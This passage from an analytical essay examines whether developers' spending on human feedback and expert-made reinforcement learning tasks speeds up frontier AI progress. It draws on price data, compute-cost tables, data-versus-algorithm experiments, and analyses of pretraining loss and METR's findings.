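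Christiano later added a footnote with a "wild guess" about his own effect. He wrote that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. But they cover only his work, and the complaint is about everyone who developed RLHF. He also thinks the stronger complaint is that safety researchers helped to train large language models at all, with or without RLHF.

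### After reasoning models

Reasoning models make RLHF look less essential to later progress. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason at length from automatic checks, without any human comparisons, so developers would have had a good reason to apply reinforcement learning to language models even without RLHF. However, its pretraining data included answers written by OpenAI's models, so it isn't clean evidence of what would have happened if RLHF had never been invented.

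Human feedback kept improving chatbots after the boom began. In the 2024 interview, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast said the then-current GPT-4 was about 100 Elo points above the original, and Schulman attributed most of the difference to post-training. A model with that lead wins about 64 percent of head-to-head comparisons. Schulman listed better and more plentiful data, new kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of releasing a model and collecting new data, which together gave "a pretty good effective compute increase". He didn't separate the effect of human feedback from the rest, and the rating measures people's approval rather than capability itself.

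The argument about money is compatible with reasoning models, because training them takes a lot of computing power, and investors who discovered AI through ChatGPT may have helped pay for it. If RLHF sped up the frontier by more than a few days, it most likely did so by attracting this investment. That gives little support to premise 5 as a claim about today's human feedback, because a good chatbot could surprise the public only once. Another hundred thousand expert judgements could speed up progress only through what models learn from them.

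## Whether spending on human judgement speeds up the frontier today

AI developers now pay experts on a larger scale than anyone did when OpenAI built ChatGPT. If premise 5 holds today, this spending should make the most capable models arrive sooner. Developers clearly think the experts' work is worth buying, but they are also buying more of everything else, so the effect of that work is hard to isolate.

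### What developers pay

Most of the public prices come from the interviews that Barber and Denain published in January 2026.

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One exceptionally complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| A working copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

A developer that wants exclusive use of a task or environment pays about four to five times as much. Individual purchases are still small by the industry's standards. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies to train its ChatGPT Agent, and that 500 copies would cost $10 million.

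Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025. They put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 at $19 billion, about twice the 2025 figure. These figures suggest that a developer spends very roughly $1 on environments for every $20 on compute, though they are for different companies and Anthropic is the smaller one.

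Sales figures from the companies that recruit experts are more recent. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from AI model developers, according to a financial document described by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. At June's rate, its revenue would be $2 billion a year. Kourabi and Patel put the revenue of its competitor Surge AI at close to $1 billion a year. Together, the two companies were therefore selling about $3 billion of work a year to all their customers, less than a sixth of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute alone.

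Not all of that money pays for human judgement. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. It also spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). But sales figures leave out the experts whom developers employ directly, and OpenAI and xAI have been building their own teams.

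Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the need for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Mercor sells that knowledge, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. Mercor also forecasts that AI model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from startups and large companies that adapt models to their own work. Its business could therefore grow without speeding up frontier progress.

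### Why a cheap task can be a bad buy

A task's price is only part of what it costs to use. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the rest. Suppose one attempt at a long task takes 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, which is what users of xAI's model Grok 4 paid at the time, the attempt costs $7.50. A group of 64 attempts costs $480, and a developer that uses the task in five training runs spends

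500,000 × 64 × 5 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $2,400

Tasks and compute are complements, so each is worth more when there is enough of the other. A developer that saves a few hundred dollars on a task and then spends $2,400 training on it may lose more than it saved if the cheaper task has a faulty grader or teaches the model little.

Whether spending on human judgement speeds up the frontier today depends heavily on the cost of the attempts at each task. Suppose a $100 task wastes half the compute spent on it, and a $1,000 task wastes only a tenth. These shares are invented for illustration. The two tasks can be compared fairly by adding each one's price to the cost of its compute, then dividing by the share of that compute that is useful.

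| Tokens per attempt, price per million | Compute for 320 attempts | Cost per useful task, cheap | Cost per useful task, expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 at $5 | $32 | $264 | $1,147 |
| 100,000 at $15 | $480 | $1,160 | $1,644 |
| 500,000 at $5 | $800 | $1,800 | $2,000 |
| 500,000 at $15 | $2,400 | $5,000 | $3,778 |

The expensive task is better value only in the last row. With these shares, the two tasks are equally good value at about $1,000 of compute per task.

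The other rows are plausible. Attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks average about 20,000 tokens, and Erdil and colleagues put frontier tasks at around 100,000 in August 2025. They chose $15 because a developer could sell the same computing time to users at that price. But the list price can easily be three times the developer's computing cost, and a developer with spare capacity loses no sales by using it for training. Barber and Denain quote the $2,400 as what developers spend per task, but Erdil and colleagues estimated about $500 for August 2025 and reached $2,400 by extrapolating the length of attempts a year ahead.

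One forecast was that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. A more sceptical estimate puts the compute for a hard programming task at $10 to $1,000, and the price of the average task at a tenth of the forecast or less. On this view, developers will spend about a tenth as much on environments as on reinforcement learning compute, because they can order more compute from an established industry but can't expand the supply of good tasks nearly as fast. The January 2026 prices of $200 to $2,000 don't show which view is right, because that range includes most of what either side would predict for that date.

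Erdil and colleagues also have a stake in the answer, because they wrote the argument for Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks. Their reasoning is sound, and strongest for hard cases, which need the most attempts. But it supports the use of good tasks in general, not necessarily ones made by people.

AI developers can produce programming tasks for training without paying experts to write them. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A program keeps those that fix a described problem and include tests. A language model writes the installation instructions, and another program confirms that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Only 21,336 tasks remain, fewer than one in 20, but no expert had to write any of them. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. At $200 to $2,000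 each, custom-made tasks would have cost it about $5 million to $49 million. The programmers who wrote the fixes and tests did use their judgement, but they did so for their own projects, and spending money now can't speed up work they have already done.

### What more money would buy

If a developer has divided its budget well, the last dollar it spends on tasks helps as much as the last dollar it spends on compute. Otherwise it would gain by moving money from one to the other. For a developer that spends $1 billion on tasks and $19 billion on compute, spending a tenth more on tasks, or $100 million, should help about as much as spending another $100 million on compute, which would increase its compute by about half a percent. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by that much in less than a day.

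That estimate applies only to small changes. A developer that lost all its tasks would suffer far more than one that lost a twentieth of its compute, because the first would have no use for most of its reinforcement learning compute. So the small share of the budget spent on tasks doesn't show that they are unimportant.

The estimate also assumes that the developer can buy more tasks of the same quality, which Barber and Denain's interviewees said was their main difficulty. One founder said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher worried about contractors secretly using a language model to do the work. If good tasks are scarce for these reasons, another thousand of them could be worth much more than their price, but a larger budget might just produce more bad ones. In that case, improving how experts' work is checked would speed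 up the frontier more than hiring more experts.

If a developer's compute doubles every year and each unit of compute needs a matching supply of tasks, the developer has to double its supply of tasks every year just to keep up. Erdil and colleagues expect spending on compute and tasks to rise in proportion. In that case, rising spending on experts would sustain the current rate of progress without raising it.

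### Better data and better algorithms

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever growth in compute can't explain. Some researchers think much of this remainder comes from better data. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Qwen3's developers trained it on much more text, and on text chosen or generated to teach the skills people test. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also calls it quite plausible that better data accounts for a large part of the measured efficiency gains.

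According to this argument, AI progress also comes from the billions of dollars that developers have paid doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions and worked answers. If so, part of the progress may be narrower than it looks, because models may have been trained on material that closely resembles the tests used to measure them.

Comparing finished models can't show how much the data contributed, because several things changed between them. A better test is to train models on every combination of old and new recipes with old and new data. Researchers have since done this on a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one publicly documented model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly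 multiple-choice questions. Then they measured how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match an older one's score.

At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. The two kinds of improvement had mostly independent effects on scores, since adding a model effect to a data effect explained 88 percent of the variation. But upgrading both together gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, rather than the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give. With the new data in place, the new recipe therefore added rather little at this scale.

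Small experiments may understate the benefit of better training recipes, because many recipe changes are meant to keep very large runs stable or affordable, and small runs don't need that help. On the other hand, small models may benefit more than large ones from careful filtering, since they have less capacity to waste on bad text. Even a run of 10^25 operations is a million times larger than the largest in the experiment.

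The result is even weaker evidence about human feedback. All the datasets contain text for pretraining, and most are different selections from the same crawl of the web. The oldest, OpenWebText, did rely on people's choices, because it consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. But much of the later improvement came from programs that extract text more cleanly or predict which pages will make a model better. People have to design and test these programs, but they needn't read or judge more than a few of the pages. The experiment included no expert demonstrations, comparisons, rubrics or tasks for reinforcement learning, so it supports the claim that data matters but doesn't show whether paying experts makes a difference.

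### The case against experts

The distinction between making data and researching how to make it is also central to the sceptical view. One estimate is that if every company had to limit its spending on expert-made examples and labels to about $100 million a year, AI progress would be less than 25 percent slower. The reasons for it are these:

- Companies spend much more on researchers and on compute for experiments than on the examples themselves.
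- AI models are especially good at speeding up data production, so most of the improvement in environments has come from better models and better methods, not from more human labour.
- Most labelling requires generally good judgement, and only some of it requires more expertise than the model has.
- Models improve in fields where developers seem to buy few expert labels. Anthropic, for example, doesn't appear to hire many mathematicians or security specialists to label data, yet its models have become very good at both.

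The automated production of coding tasks is consistent with the second reason. Models can also create new problems by inserting bugs into working code, and a program can confirm that each bug breaks a test. Mercor spends heavily on running AI models, which suggests that even a company built on human expertise now automates much of its work.

The point about judgement partly matches earlier findings. In the Skywork experiment, people became much more useful once they had guidelines, search engines and AI assistants, and nobody needed to be a leading specialist. But people who write legal rubrics or proofs must know law or mathematics, and the premise holds best for that kind of work.

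Evidence is mixed on transfer, where training in one field improves a model in another. Experiments in which models learned hard tasks from easy labels support the sceptics. But a founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks transfer poorly to other abilities, and developers have been buying more tasks in office work, medicine and finance, which would be a waste if training on maths and code were enough. Mathematics is also a doubtful example of transfer. Surge AI and Mercor both recruit mathematicians, and Kourabi and Patel credit large amounts of maths and code data for the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anthropic's models may owe their strength in mathematics to known answers and computer-checked proofs, which need no expert for each example, rather than to transfer.

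The sceptics also say that spending on data isn't growing very fast. By mid-2026 this was hard to reconcile with Mercor's growth, as its monthly revenue was well above its average for the half-year. But Mercor took some of this business from competitors. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, and several developers mostly stopped buying from it after Meta took over much of the company, so the market as a whole has grown more slowly than Mercor.

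Even if the estimate is right, the effect could be sizeable. At three quarters of the normal pace, a year's progress takes 16 months, so removing such a limit would speed up the field by as much as a third. The estimate is an informed guess and only an upper bound, so the true effect could also be close to zero. It also covers the total effect of spending beyond $100 million a year, while a developer deciding whether to hire more experts needs to know the effect of the next $100 million.

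### When models surpass the experts

If human judgement contributes to progress now, progress might slow once no expert can improve on the model's work. Forethought, a research organisation, considers how this would affect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each improvement helps them make the next one sooner.

Today's developers improve their data mostly by drawing on skill that already exists. They filter out bad text, pay former bankers to demonstrate how to build a financial model, or have an AI recreate human-written software. Forethought calls the best data available this way the "human-quality ceiling". To get past it, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any they had seen, by thinking for longer or by setting themselves harder problems with checkable answers. Forethought considers this possible but slower.

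New ideas are also a problem, because today's models can't learn a subject thoroughly from a few papers. A model knows the Transformer well because people have written millions of articles, explanations and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it, so the developer would have to generate the missing material or find a training method that needs less of it.

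Forethought concludes that these problems would slow the explosion but not stop it accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months with human help.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With human help | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
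| The delay compounds with each step | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

In the middle row, the whole process takes longer, but each step is still shorter than the one before. The last row multiplies the original times by 1.5, 1.5 squared and 1.5 cubed in turn, and the acceleration disappears.

So the conclusion depends on the delay staying proportional. That seems reasonable for mathematics or programming, where a program can check work that no person could have produced. It is less obvious for research strategy and other work that people assess by judgement, because errors may get harder to detect as the work gets more advanced. Forethought would be surprised if all these problems together more than doubled the length of the explosion. It also points out that data in many areas has been approaching the human ceiling for some time, and that the effect is probably small if progress there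 hasn't slowed.

Forethought is less confident about the period before AI systems can do AI research by themselves. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from, but little data that shows good research taste, such as a sense of which experiment to run next. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to build tasks for most parts of a researcher's job. Human judgement would then speed up the frontier most in the years just before AI systems could do the research without it.

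### The fall in pretraining loss

The most striking recent acceleration happened in pretraining, where human feedback has little direct influence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code held out of training. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each actual next token. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a typical probability of 37 percent. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47 percent, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

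In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Comparisons, rubrics and reinforcement learning tasks can't directly explain the faster fall in loss, because OpenAI measures the loss on the base model, before those stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Human judgement could still affect the loss indirectly. Kourabi and Patel report that developers feed records of earlier attempts at tasks back into a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and models trained on human feedback also help researchers with their work. But OpenAI attributes the faster fall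 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, and doesn't mention experts' data.

The factor of seven also depends on how slow the earlier years were. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Such a recovery can look dramatic even if the average pace over the whole period hasn't changed. If a loss that normally falls by 0.05 a year stalls for two years and then makes up all the lost ground in six months, it falls by 0.125 in that half-year, five times the normal rate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an article on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but describes this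 as unlikely.

OpenAI's models improved a great deal during the years when the loss hardly changed. Anthropic has compared the losses with scores on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the results.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
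| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, capability rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. These gains are better evidence for premise 5 than anything in pretraining, because reinforcement learning needs tasks and people made many of them. But OpenAI also increased compute, improved its methods and bought more data at the same time, so the table can't show how much each contributed. The early reasoning models also learned largely from existing maths and programming problems with checkable answers.

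### Telling a cause from a companion

Anthropic discussed its billion-dollar budget for environments in September 2025, and METR dates the near-doubling of the company's rate of progress to October. This timing could easily be misread as showing that the tasks in those environments caused the speed-up.

METR's best guess is that the use of AI in Anthropic's own research accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a summary of METR's findings, that new data may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking that reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up similarly about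 a year later. Perhaps Anthropic just scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning later. If so, purchased tasks may have contributed more than METR's estimate suggests, alongside compute and methods.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months, though METR was not confident about this. If data is not in short supply, buying more of it will speed up progress only a little. But data might be plentiful because Anthropic has been buying so much.

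Spending on experts can rise alongside AI capability even if the experts contribute nothing. For example, a company whose models sell well can double its budgets for compute, researchers and experts together. Spending on experts speeds up progress only if progress would change when that spending changed and everything else stayed the same.

A developer could test this by listing 40 fields of work, choosing 20 at random, and buying expert tasks only in those. The other 20 would get automatically generated tasks, and every field would get the same amount of training compute. Independent experts would then grade the next model on new work in all 40. If scores rose by 12 points in the fields with expert tasks and by 9 in the others, the expert tasks would have added at least 3 points. They might have added more, because some of the 9-point gain could be transfer from the fields with expert tasks.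 To measure that transfer, the developer would need to train another copy of the model without any expert tasks.

Interruptions to the supply of expert data offer an easier way to test whether it drives progress. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026, and several developers had earlier left Scale AI at short notice. If expert data drives progress, these developers' progress should have slowed for a while in the fields the lost supplier covered, relative to other fields. Finding another supplier quickly would hide the effect, but the developers could use their own records to determine how many weeks of data they had lost and in which subjects.

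To show that expert tasks raise the rate of progress rather than give a one-time gain, a developer would have to repeat the lottery with several generations of models and find that the fields with expert tasks increased their lead each time. No developer has published such a test. For now, premise 5 is most credible in a modest form, in which well-made expert tasks help sustain the current pace of progress in work that programs can't easily check. There is only weak evidence that buying more of these tasks would raise that pace.
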